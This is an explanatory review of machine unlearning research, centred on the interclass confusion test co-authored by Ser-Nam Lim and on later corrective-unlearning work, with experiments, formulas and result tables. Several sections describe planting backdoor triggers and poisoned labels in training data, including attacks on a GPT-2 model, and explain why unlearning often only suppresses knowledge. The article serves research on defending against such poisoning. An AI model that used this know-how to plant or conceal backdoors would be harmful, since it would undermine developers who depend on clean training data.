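# What Ser-Nam Lim's unlearning evaluations imply about removing capabilities from AI models

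## What machine unlearning is, and Lim's part in testing it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or the knowledge they carry, no longer affect it. Much of the work grew out of privacy law. For example, someone may ask a company to delete their photos after it has already trained a model on them. Researchers have since proposed similar techniques for repairing models that learned from corrupted data and for removing dangerous knowledge from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It is hard to check whether these techniques work. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2023) showed that common tests of unlearning miss some of what a model retains. Ser-Nam Lim, a computer vision researcher, is one of the paper's six authors.

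### Why remove anything from a trained model

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts slightly with each batch of examples. The trained weights reflect a great many examples, and no particular part of the file holds any one photo or document. A company can find a customer's row in a database and delete it, but nobody can find a training example in a model's weights and remove it cleanly, a contrast that Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) draw in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

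Most of the older literature cites deletion requests as the reason to attempt unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues caution that this reading is still in dispute. If it holds, a company might have to remove a person's data from its trained models too. Scrapping a whole model because one person among thousands asked would be disproportionate, and training a new one is expensive even if the company handles requests in batches. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Highlights from FPF's July 2025 Technologist Roundtable* (2025) describes a meeting where data protection authorities and academics discussed the technical side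 of unlearning.

Developers may also need to remove corrupted data. They cannot vet everything they scrape from the web, and they may learn only after training that someone tampered with part of it. An attacker might add a small patch of white pixels to some training images and give them all the same wrong label, so that the trained model misreads any image with the patch. Annotators can also systematically confuse two classes by mistake. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that removing corrupted data differs from meeting a privacy request. Removing good data for privacy reasons typically makes a model worse, while removing corrupted data should improve it, at least on the inputs that the corruption affected. Removing corrupted data also doesn't require a privacy guarantee. Finally, a person who asks for deletion specifies which data to delete,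 but a developer looking for tampered samples will usually find only some of them.

The newest motive for unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, are concerned with models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, or exploit weaknesses in software. Here the data are a problem because they are accurate, not because they are faulty or a user has withdrawn consent. Much of the knowledge also has good uses, in medicine or in defending computer networks, so removing it makes the model less useful for those purposes.

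### The retrained model as reference

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 public competition connected with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers trained a model to guess people's ages from photos of their faces, then supposed that some of those people had asked for their photos to be deleted. More than a thousand teams submitted methods for removing the influence of those photos from the model.

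Suppose a developer trains an age guesser on 10,000 portraits, and a woman of sixty withdraws five portraits of herself. Those five are the *forget set*, the examples the developer gives an unlearning method to remove. The remaining 9,995 are the *retain set*. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the *retrained model*, and the five portraits cannot have influenced it. Researchers use it as the reference for success. The harder it is to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, the better the unlearning.

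If the retrained model is shown one of the five withdrawn portraits, it will probably guess an age near sixty. It was never trained on that picture, but it learned what sixty tends to look like from the many other sixty-year-olds in the retain set. A correct answer on a forgotten photo is therefore no sign that unlearning failed. If an unlearned model instead puts the woman in her twenties, that mistake doesn't show that unlearning worked, because the model has moved away from the reference. Such an odd mistake might even alert an observer that her portraits were once in the training data.

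The models differ in a subtler way. The original model may be much more confident about those five pictures than a retrained model would be, because it was fitted to their particular details. *Memorization* is what a model retains about the particular examples in the forget set. The forget set can also affect how a model handles pictures it has never seen, which is called *property generalization*. Five portraits of one woman will hardly affect this. But if the withdrawn portraits had been the only ones of people over eighty, a retrained model would do worse on new portraits of people that age, and a faithful unlearning method would have to reproduce that drop in performance.

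Retraining is one form of *exact unlearning*, which removes the influence of the forget set completely. Another form requires less computation: a developer splits the training data among several sub-models from the start, and later retrains only those that used the withdrawn examples. This saves nothing if the forget set is scattered across all the sub-models, and a developer cannot apply it to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Most research therefore goes into *inexact unlearning*, which Triantafillou and colleagues call approximate unlearning. It adjusts the existing weights and aims to approximate the retrained model with much less computation. The competition stopped any method that took longer than roughly a fifth of the time needed to retrain. Some inexact methods come with proofs, but these rest on mathematical assumptions that often don't hold in practical systems, and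 for deep networks there is usually no guarantee.

"Near the retrained model" needs a definition, and a slightly fiddly one, because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds end in different weights. The comparison is therefore between two spreads of models. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method. Triantafillou and colleagues require that, for every set R of possible models,

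Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and that the same inequality hold with the two probabilities exchanged. A(D∖S) is retraining without the forget set, and U(A(D), S, D) is training on everything and then unlearning. When ε and δ are both zero the two spreads coincide, which is exact unlearning. The larger they are, the easier it is to tell the models apart.

Nobody can compute ε directly for a deep network, so the organisers estimated it by testing how reliably they could tell unlearned models from retrained ones. They produced many models of each kind, ran a single forget-set photo through all of them, and recorded how confident each model was in the correct answer. Then they searched for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the unlearned models' scores from the retrained models' scores. If the best rule is wrong half the time in each direction, the estimate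 of ε is zero. If it is wrong only one time in ten in each direction, then (leaving δ aside) the estimate is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, about 2.2, and the two kinds of model differ detectably in their confidence on that photo. The organisers combined the results over all the forget-set photos, and lowered a method's score if its model was less accurate than the retrained ones, since a method could otherwise score well by damaging the model.

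This procedure is careful, but its result still depends on what the tester measures. A different rule, or a measurement other than confidence on the forgotten photos, might separate models that these cut-offs could not, so a low estimate of ε is weaker evidence than a low ε would be.

### Three aims under one word

The definition concerns a list of examples and their influence, not what the portraits show, and this is about right for a deletion request. But people also use "unlearning" to mean removing a body of knowledge, such as what Spiderman looks like or how to synthesize a certain toxin, wherever in the data the model picked it up. They also use it to mean removing a capability, so that the model can no longer do a certain thing at all, whether by recalling stored facts or by working the answer out.

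Success in removing examples does not establish either of the others, even when the developer retrains from scratch, so that ε is zero. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A model retrained without any document that contained the number still has plenty of information about how phone numbers are formed, and it may generate that number anyway. Retraining guarantees only that the documents no longer influence the model.

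For a concept like Spiderman, it isn't clear which training examples to exclude. If developers leave out every copyrighted image, photos of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween remain. If they leave out comics, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, the model loses a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the retrained model, which the field often calls the gold standard, is hard to use as a baseline here because someone must first draw a more or less arbitrary boundary around the data. They give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it without unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The character appeared in its training data only through personal photographs, but the model can still produce a picture in response to the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

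The forget set may well have been too small, and a developer who had also removed the personal photographs may well have got a different result. If a forget set covered everything from which a model could learn a subject, removing the examples would have much the same effect as removing the knowledge. But it is hard to find such a set and to know that it is complete.

A further difficulty in removing a capability is that a model may be able to rebuild it by combining other information. Barez and colleagues argue that a model which has lost a specific route for making a chemical may reconstruct it from the ordinary chemistry it retains. They present this as a general limit on unlearning, but they illustrate it with hypothetical cases and don't measure how often it happens. A user can also supply the missing information. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model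 without one person's records, and someone then enters that person's address and demographic details. The model makes a good guess about the person's health because it has learned from the records of similar people. No unlearning method that works on the person's own records could have prevented this, since retraining had already removed all the influence of those records.

Developers can more easily stop a model from giving unwanted answers than remove the knowledge behind them. *Suppression* is a change that keeps a model from showing knowledge its weights still hold. According to Bogen and colleagues, most of what is called unlearning for generative models is an attempt to suppress outputs, by further training or by editing the weights. Developers may also leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it, though a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must contain information about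 Spiderman to recognise them. Suppression is enough for some purposes. But researchers commonly judge these methods by prompting the model and checking whether the unwanted material still appears, and a model that has lost the knowledge can give the same answers as one that still holds it.

Barez and colleagues consider privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because it involves specific, identifiable data points. They think the limitations of unlearning are "particularly severe for capability control".

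### Lim and the two papers

Lim spent ten years at GE Research, General Electric's laboratory, working on video recognition, 3D reconstruction and related areas of computer vision, according to the University of Central Florida (UCF) profile *Ser Nam Lim*. Lim then led teams at Meta that built systems for automatically interpreting the images and videos users upload, and is now an associate professor of computer science at UCF. Lim's UCF pages list research interests in image and video generation, augmented reality, models that combine vision with language, and the detection of manipulated media, but not unlearning.

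The paper on testing went through three versions, and Lim is an author of only the last. Shashwat Goel, Ameya Prabhu and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru wrote the first two, dated 17 January and 23 February 2022. The third, dated 22 February 2023, has a new title, *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, and adds Amartya Sanyal, Lim and Philip Torr as authors. Later writers cite the work under either year, which can make it look like two papers. Its main contribution is the *interclass confusion test*, which swaps labels between two classes before training and then checks whether unlearning the swapped examples removes the confusion.

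*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024) is by the other five, with Goel and Prabhu as equal first authors, followed by Torr, Kumaraguru and Sanyal. It examines how well unlearning works when a developer has found only part of the bad data. Lim is not an author, and Lim's only connection with the results is that Goel and colleagues use the interclass confusion test for one of their two kinds of corruption. Prabhu, Sanyal and Torr, but not Lim, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* with many others, and they cite the earlier paper there in calling for adversarial tests of unlearning.

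Searches of the web, news and preprints found no public statement by Lim on unlearning or removing capabilities, apart from a co-authored paper, *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. Its abstract gives two reasons for wanting to delete training data: the storage of personal data and the harm done by corrupted data. It does not mention dangerous knowledge. Applying the paper's results to dangerous capabilities is an inference that Lim has not publicly endorsed.

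## A test that plants an error and checks whether unlearning removes it

Before the interclass confusion test, researchers usually tested an unlearning method by removing either a random sample of the training data or every example of one class. They then compared the unlearned model's weights or outputs with those of a retrained model, or measured how fast the unlearned model relearned the removed examples. Some ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to try to infer whether a given example was in its training data. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* sets out three requirements for such tests, and none of the earlier tests meets all three.

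### What a fair test needs

A model that has really forgotten should never fail the test. The six authors count unlearning as successful if any training procedure could have produced the same kind of model from the retain set alone, whereas the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues use fixes the procedure. Even an untrained network with random weights meets the looser standard because, though useless, it holds nothing from the forget set. It would still fail a test that measures the distance to one particular retrained model.

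Scores should also be comparable between methods that train models differently, but relearning times are not. Relearning time is the number of passes through the forget set that an unlearned model needs before its loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are) drops below a threshold. The tester has to choose the threshold, and the learning rate and other training settings affect how fast and how far the loss falls. A slow recovery may therefore reflect the settings rather than what the model has lost. Comparing the model with a retrained one put through the same relearning weakens this objection, though the choice of settings still matters.

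Finally, a test should detect property generalization. Membership inference can't, because it only tests whether particular examples were in the training data. Removing a random sample doesn't help much either, because the sample probably has no distinctive effect on unseen examples, so the tester doesn't know what to look for.

Another problem with weight distance is that two networks can be as close as you like in weights and test error, yet far apart in robustness and fairness (the paper's Theorem 1). Robustness here means that tiny deliberate changes to an input don't flip the answer, and fairness means similar accuracy for a majority and a minority group.

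They prove it by building such a pair. The two networks are identical except for one number in the first layer, which is zero in one network and very small in the other. That number controls how much a single input feature counts. The later layers magnify the feature so much that it outweighs all the others even when the number is very small. Suppose the feature is zero for 99% of examples and points to the wrong answer for the remaining 1%, the minority. The network with the zero doesn't use the feature and gets every example right. The other gets only the minority wrong, so their test errors differ by one percentage point. But a small change to the feature also flips the second network's answers on the majority, so under such changes the two error rates differ by at least 98 points.

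These linear networks were made for the purpose, and the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything like them. But it does mean a small distance guarantees nothing. A large distance isn't informative either, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights without changing what it computes, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*.

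### Swapping cats and dogs

The six authors' answer is to plant something in the forget set that the tester can look for later. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photos in ten classes, with 40,000 images for training. The interclass confusion test then goes as follows:

1. The tester picks 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs, half of each class, and swaps their labels.
2. The tester trains a model on all 40,000 images, including the 4,000 with wrong labels.
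3. The tester gives those 4,000 images to an unlearning method as the forget set.
4. The tester counts how often the unlearned model still takes cats for dogs and dogs for cats, first on the 4,000 swapped images and then on 2,000 cats and dogs it has never seen.

Confusion on the swapped images measures memorization, and confusion on the unseen ones measures property generalization. The score is the *targeted error*: the number of cats classified as dogs plus the number of dogs classified as cats, divided by the number of cats and dogs shown. A cat classified as a frog doesn't count. This keeps the planted error apart from general damage to the model. A model that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, but its targeted error is only 10%. (For the same reason, a low targeted error means little unless the model is also still accurate.)

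Before any unlearning, the model confused 3,016 of the 4,000 images with swapped labels and 927 of the 2,000 unseen cat and dog images, where it did little better than guessing. A model retrained without the swapped labels still confused 390 and 184, just under 10% of each set. An unlearning method should therefore aim for the retrained model's score, not zero.

### Retraining only the end of the network

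In an image classifier, early layers pick up generic patterns, later layers pick up features more specific to the dataset, and the last layer turns those features into a score for each class. Two simple unlearning methods test how deep in the network the planted error sits by changing only the last k layers and freezing the rest. EU-k, short for exact unlearning, retrains those layers from scratch on the retain set. CF-k, short for catastrophic forgetting, fine-tunes them on the retain set from their existing weights, for half as long. It relies on neural networks' tendency to lose earlier knowledge when training continues without the relevant data.

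They first compared these baselines with published methods in a separate, easier setting. The data were a small five-class subset of CIFAR-10, the task was to remove one whole class, and no labels were swapped. Targeted error here is the share of pictures from the removed class that the model still assigns to that class.

| Model | Targeted error, forget set | Targeted error, unseen images | Time |
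|---|---|---|---|
| Original model for Fisher | 92.3% | 97.6% | – |
| Fisher | 94.6% | 98.0% | 142 s |
| Original model for the rows below | 98.0% | 97.3% | – |
| EU-1 | 9.6% | 4.3% | 9.4 s |
| EU-10 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 10.8 s |
| Full retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3 s |

Fisher, a published method, adds noise to the weights based on an estimate of how much each weight matters. It worked badly with the authors' training settings, so they ran it on a model trained with its inventors' settings, and its scores should be compared with that model's. Even then, it removed nothing and took over fourteen times as long as retraining with the same settings. EU-10 nearly matched full retraining but saved only a second and a half, so the result is stronger evidence against Fisher than for EU-10.

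The main experiment ran the standard class-removal test and the confusion test on a 110-layer network, using the full CIFAR-10 and 100-class CIFAR-100 datasets and varying k. EU-1 passed the class-removal test, scoring the same as the retrained model, even though 109 of its 110 layers were unchanged from training on the forget set. On the confusion test it was still far from the retrained model, and confusion fell only gradually as unlearning covered more layers. On CIFAR-10, CF-10 left 1,226 of the 4,000 swapped images and 335 of the 2,000 unseen images confused. CF-50 left 569 and 229, fairly close to retraining. On CIFAR-100, with 400 maples and oaks swapped, the original model confused 395 of them, CF-10 confused 325, and CF-50 confused 86, against 64 after retraining.

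Class removal misses this because a new last layer can stop the model from naming the removed class, however well the layers below still recognise it. For example, if the new layer trains on data without aeroplanes, it is never rewarded for answering "aeroplane", so the model stops giving that answer. But with swapped labels, the new last layer has to tell cats from dogs using features that the earlier layers learned partly from wrong labels, and it probably can't fully correct for those errors.

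Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. On the eight classes that the swap didn't touch, the error rate was 6.9% for the original model, 6.6% for EU-1 and 6.4% for the retrained model. When the researchers gave the chosen images random wrong labels instead, they could detect what the model had memorized but not the effect on unseen images. The confusion test also has a limit. After retraining the final half of the network, the researchers couldn't tell whether most of the planted error was gone or the test had stopped detecting it.

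### Later evidence on shallow forgetting

Other researchers have since found the same weakness in class-removal tests, using different methods and measurements. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) trained only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 model to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class blanked out. The training took 6.2 seconds, and the resulting model beat five published unlearning methods on membership inference, even though every layer below the last was unchanged.

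In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) restricted existing unlearning methods to updating only the last layer. In most cases this worked as well as updating the whole network, or slightly better. They also tied each class's last-layer weights to the average features of that class, so that the last layer could no longer suppress a class by itself. One common method, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set, had cut accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, but accuracy stayed at 81% when the weights were tied.

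Their other main piece of evidence is harder to interpret. They froze the features of unlearned models and trained a new last layer on all the data, including the forgotten class, a technique known as a linear probe. After random-label unlearning, the probe recognised the forgotten class 92% of the time, against 94% for the original model. But the same probe scored 77% on a model retrained without the class, because features learned from other pictures also help recognise aeroplanes. When they removed one class from CIFAR-100, the retrained model's score was 85%, higher than the original's 75%. A probe can show that knowledge survived only if it scores higher on the unlearned model than on a retrained one. The depth of the trace also matters. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) treats some class information in early layers as unsurprising, since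 those layers hold features that many classes share, and takes traces in deeper layers as the sign of failure.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) dealt with the baseline problem by training ten models without the forgotten class and measuring how similar an unlearned model's features were to theirs, on a scale where 1 means identical. Another model retrained the same way scored 0.80 on the forgotten images, which shows how much training runs differ by chance. SCRUB, a well-known unlearning method, brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept 99% on the rest, but it scored only 0.52, lower than the 0.58 scored by the original model before any unlearning.

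These experiments all used small pictures, but the pattern also appears at a larger scale. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos. Every method it tested left features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Some left features that resembled neither, which looks more like damage than forgetting.

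Avoiding the forgotten class too thoroughly can also reveal that a model was unlearned rather than retrained. Networks trained without automobiles tend to mistake them for trucks. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) built a simple detector that uses a model's truck score to decide whether a picture shows a truck. It labelled 90% of automobiles as trucks when applied to retrained models, but only 9.7% when applied to models unlearned with SCRUB and 6.5% with SalUn, another popular method. Both methods would pass a test that only checks whether the model still answers "automobile", although neither produces a model that behaves like a retrained one.

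Membership inference has a similar weakness when testers average over randomly chosen examples. Hayes and colleagues found that attacks tailored to each example expose much more than the usual ones. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) picked out especially vulnerable examples or planted unusual ones, and found more leakage than tests on random examples had shown. As with the swapped labels, a tester learns more from a forget set chosen to be hard to forget.

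### Why a method may need to learn

To pass the confusion test, an unlearned model must gain an ability the original lacked, so removing information can't be enough. Half of the cat and dog images in the training data have swapped labels, so the original model never properly learns to tell the two apart. A model retrained without the mislabeled images learns the difference from the remaining half, which is labeled correctly. The researchers therefore expected methods that don't use the retain set to do badly on the test, and conjectured that any method meant for arbitrary deletions must be able to learn.

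Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved something close to this for a small artificial network. (Sanyal also co-wrote the paper on the confusion test.) Every example in their construction contains a shortcut, a number that always agrees with the label. Every example also contains a second clue that agrees with the label in a large group of examples and contradicts it in a small one. Let ε be the small group's share of the data. The clue has strength ε in the large group and 1−ε in the small group, so its total effect is (1−ε)ε − ε(1−ε), which is zero. A model trained on all the data learns the shortcut and never picks up the clue. A model retrained without the small group, however small that group is, comes to rely almost entirely on the clue.

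Unlearning with random labels doesn't reach the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the clue, even with fine-tuning on the retain set. The shortcut ends up (1−ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the clue, or about fifty times if the deleted group is 1% of the data. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set, does reach that balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

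The construction is contrived, so the experiments on real networks matter more. Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove a fifth of the training data from CIFAR-100 models, and none produced features close to those of a model retrained without that data. They then froze the features and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy, but the model unlearned with random labels reached 75% because it had lost useful features that retraining kept.

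### What a pass would mean

A method meant to handle arbitrary deletions must pass the confusion test, but passing isn't sufficient. A model may stop confusing cats and dogs and still retain other traces of the forget set. The paper states this limitation and leaves open what score should count as passing on real data, where even a retrained model makes some of the same mistakes.

The test also requires control over training, because the tester has to swap the labels beforehand. It can therefore assess an unlearning method but can't audit a finished model that someone else trained. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still uses the test as a benchmark on the same two CIFAR collections.

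A planted error is also probably easier to remove than a skill. The retain set contains thousands of correctly labelled cats and dogs, so further training on it counteracts the confusion. With a skill, the retained data may instead help the model rebuild it, as in the chemistry example from Barez and colleagues. The test also assumes that the unlearning method is given every swapped image, which makes removal easier. Five of the six authors dropped this assumption in their later study.

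## Removing an effect when only part of the bad data is known

Suppose someone has slipped 500 doctored photos into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The developer learns of this only after training a model, inspects a random sample of the data, and finds 50 of the doctored photos. *Corrective unlearning* is the task of removing the effect of all 500 using only the 50 that were found. Goel and colleagues, who introduced the term, write α for the *identified fraction*, the share of the bad data that is given to the unlearning method. Here α is 0.1. In the original confusion test, α is 1.

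The method should restore correct answers on the inputs the bad data affected without changing accuracy on other inputs. The reference for both is a model retrained without any of the 500 photos. Researchers can build that model because they planted the photos themselves, but a developer who has found only some of them can't.

### Why retraining stops being the ideal

For a deletion request, the problem with retraining is how much compute it takes. But if α is below 1, the retain set still contains bad examples, and a retrained model learns from them just as the original did, however much compute is available. Goel and colleagues therefore see corrective unlearning as partly a statistical problem, since a method must use the known bad examples to infer how the unknown ones affected the model.

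A developer could try to use the known bad examples to find the others. This should be easy when the tampering is crude and many bad examples are known. Results in learning theory suggest it may be impossible when the known examples are few, the tampering is subtle and the data have many dimensions. A CIFAR photo consists of 3,072 numbers, and the developer here has at most 500 examples to learn from.

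Goel and colleagues tested existing methods on two kinds of corruption. One was a planted trigger, a small white mark like the patch described earlier. It covered 0.3% of a photo's pixels in the bottom-right corner (about three pixels in a CIFAR photo), and they relabelled every marked photo as the dataset's first class, which in CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes. The other was the label swap from the confusion test. They used both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the trigger also on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans in which a model has to spot cancer. The bad data made up 1% of the training set, except that they swapped 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to get a clear effect. They varied α from 0.1 to 1.0 and compared five methods:

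- retraining from scratch on the retain set
- fine-tuning the whole network on the retain set
- SCRUB, which alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the forget set and preserving what it does on the retain set
- Bad Teacher, which trains the model to copy a random, untrained network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which edits weights directly and does no further training

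With the CIFAR triggers, retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found about 80% of the bad photos. If the developer finds 350 of the 500 and retrains on the other 49,650 photos, 150 of those still carry the mark. They are only 0.3% of the data, but the new model is no better on marked photos than the old one. Fine-tuning and SCRUB, which also train on the retain set, did poorly too. Bad Teacher unsurprisingly failed on both kinds of corruption, since random answers on the bad photos aren't correct answers.

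With swapped labels, retraining improved steadily as α rose. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, trace such differences to the *regularity* of the corruption, meaning how much the bad examples have in common. All the marked photos share one mark and one label, so a few leftover ones are enough for the model to relearn the rule and apply it to every marked photo. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so a leftover one does little harm beyond its own photo. Swapped classes fall in between.

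The rest of the data probably matters too. Once the developer has found half of the swapped cats, correctly labelled cats outnumber mislabelled ones two to one, and the model can learn from the majority. But no clean photo contradicts the rule about the white mark.

### An effect in a few weights

SSD was the exception. For each weight, it estimates how strongly the model's loss depends on that weight, once for the forget set and once for the retain set. If the ratio of the first estimate to the second exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks the weight, more so for higher ratios. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that this still works with undiscovered bad photos in the retain set because they are too small a part of it to change its average much.

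At α = 0.1, with only 50 of the 500 marked photos to work from, SSD restored correct answers on photos with the mark. But it lowered accuracy on other photos by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (from 90.52%) and 3.25 on CIFAR-100 (from 73.79%). On swapped labels, it did no better than the original model at any α. Its success with the mark also depended heavily on the settings. The researchers tried fifty combinations for each result and kept the best.

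Goel and colleagues think the link between the white mark and the wrong label sits in a few weights, so shrinking those weights breaks it. Confusion between two classes would be spread over many weights, none of them especially important, so SSD could not remove it without damaging the rest of the model. To check this, they plotted the ratios that SSD uses to choose weights. With the trigger, a few outlying weights had ratios of around 800, while with swapped labels no weight reached 200. These results fit the explanation, and so does security researchers' practice of removing triggers by pruning a small number of weights. But the plots compare only two corruptions, which also differ in other ways.

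On the lymph-node scans, SSD again worked at low α, and retraining again needed most of the bad data to be known. SCRUB did well this time because there are only two classes, so pushing the model away from the wrong answer pushes it toward the right one, which does not work with ten classes.

### What later methods improved

Inexact methods fall short even when all the bad data has been found. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight of them every poisoned example (α = 1) and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. The eight included SSD, SCRUB and the two methods from the confusion-test paper that update only the last layers. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model, GPT-2, trained to judge film reviews. No method matched retraining across the different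 attacks. Continuing to train on the clean data largely repaired an image classifier after attacks meant to lower its general accuracy, but it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular photos.

They also added faint random noise to some training images and later checked whether the model's responses still correlated with that noise. They found traces of the forget set after every method, though most had looked successful on a standard membership inference test.

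Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data doesn't move them back. The supporting experiments used simple linear models, where these shifts are easy to measure, so it is less certain how well the explanation applies to whole networks.

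Progress on the white-mark trigger itself was quick. Potion modifies SSD so that errors in estimating a weight's importance do less damage, and it changes how the developer decides when to stop. As the trigger's effect disappears, the model begins to classify the undiscovered bad photos correctly. These correct answers count as errors because the photos are still labelled "aeroplane", so successful removal looks like damage to the model. Potion therefore tracks how often the model gives the planted label on the known bad photos, and stops when that rate falls to about a fifth of its original level.

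Across all values of α in the CIFAR trigger experiments, Potion restored 93.7% of the accuracy on marked photos that a model retrained without any of the bad data would have. SSD restored 83.4%, and retraining on the retain set restored 40.7%. Potion reduced accuracy elsewhere by an average of 1.41 points, compared with 5.68 for SSD. Even with a single known bad photo, Potion reached 68%, compared with 18% for a model left alone, although results varied considerably between runs.

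Potion relies on the effect sitting in a few weights, and when Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues tried it on less regular corruptions it wrecked the model. Their own method, REM, gives the corruption somewhere else to go:

1. It adds new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. It trains the original part of the network away from the wrong labels on the known bad examples, which also harms its general accuracy.
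3. It repairs the accuracy by training on all the data, bad examples included, while sending every known bad example through the same path in the new neurons. The original part keeps training away from the wrong labels, so the corruption tends to collect in the new neurons.
4. It deletes the new neurons.

They tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted photos, using triggers, swapped classes and random wrong labels. These are averages over the three corruptions and ten values of α:

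| Method | Corrupted photos classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test photos |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining on the retain set | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

By 2025 a single method could handle both of the corruptions on which Goel and colleagues had found no successful method. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* also reports good results at α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned photos, though on poisoned CIFAR-100 Bad Teacher did better using much more computation. All of these results are for image classification with corruptions that the researchers designed.

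Another approach is to find more of the bad data. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), including Prabhu and Sanyal from the corrective-unlearning study, start from one photo that the deployed model gets wrong because of the attack. They estimate how much each training image contributed to that answer, then blur, rotate or recolour the photo, pair it with a random label, and estimate again. The contribution of poisoned training images drops consistently, while that of clean images shows no clear pattern. The developer then retrains without the images whose contribution keeps dropping. This brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two CIFAR datasets, while the next best detection methods did so in three.

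One of those attacks, Witches' Brew, shows that α can be misleading. It makes faint changes to training photos, but not their labels, so that the model misclassifies one chosen photo. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, and retraining without them stopped the attack completely. When the researchers removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still succeeded every time, so a small share of the images did nearly all the harm. To stop another attack, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, a developer had to find nearly every poisoned example. No single threshold such as 80% applies to poisoning in general, and Goel and colleagues' figure holds for a random sample of one type of bad data.

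The search also flags many clean images by mistake. In the Witches' Brew case on CIFAR-10, only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. Retraining and fine-tuning worked well despite these mistakes, but SSD and SCRUB lost a lot of accuracy. So SSD's advantage in the earlier study depended partly on a forget set that was small but contained no clean images.

### Untraining and unlearning

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) proposes separate terms based on the gap between α = 1 and α < 1. It uses *untraining* for removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and reserves *unlearning* for removing the whole behaviour or concept those examples represent, including what the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set.

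Untraining and unlearning have different reference models. For untraining, the reference is the usual retrained model, A(D∖S) in the earlier notation. For unlearning, it is A(D∖S_full), a model trained without any of the examples that carry the behaviour. S_full is the set of all such examples in the training data, and the forget set S is a representative part of it.

If S is ten ordinary photos of aeroplanes, untraining should leave the model almost unchanged, because it learned the same thing from thousands of other photos. Unlearning aeroplanes using the same ten photos should leave the model no better at recognising aeroplanes than one that never saw any. When S contains every relevant example, untraining and unlearning have the same aim.

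Triantafillou and colleagues class the paper that introduced the confusion test as untraining, because it removes a specified set of mislabelled data, and they class corrective unlearning as unlearning. In their reading, Goel and colleagues showed that methods built for untraining fail at unlearning. Both papers use cat and dog images with swapped labels, so the type of error doesn't determine which category a task belongs to. Untraining is enough only when the forget set contains every swapped image.

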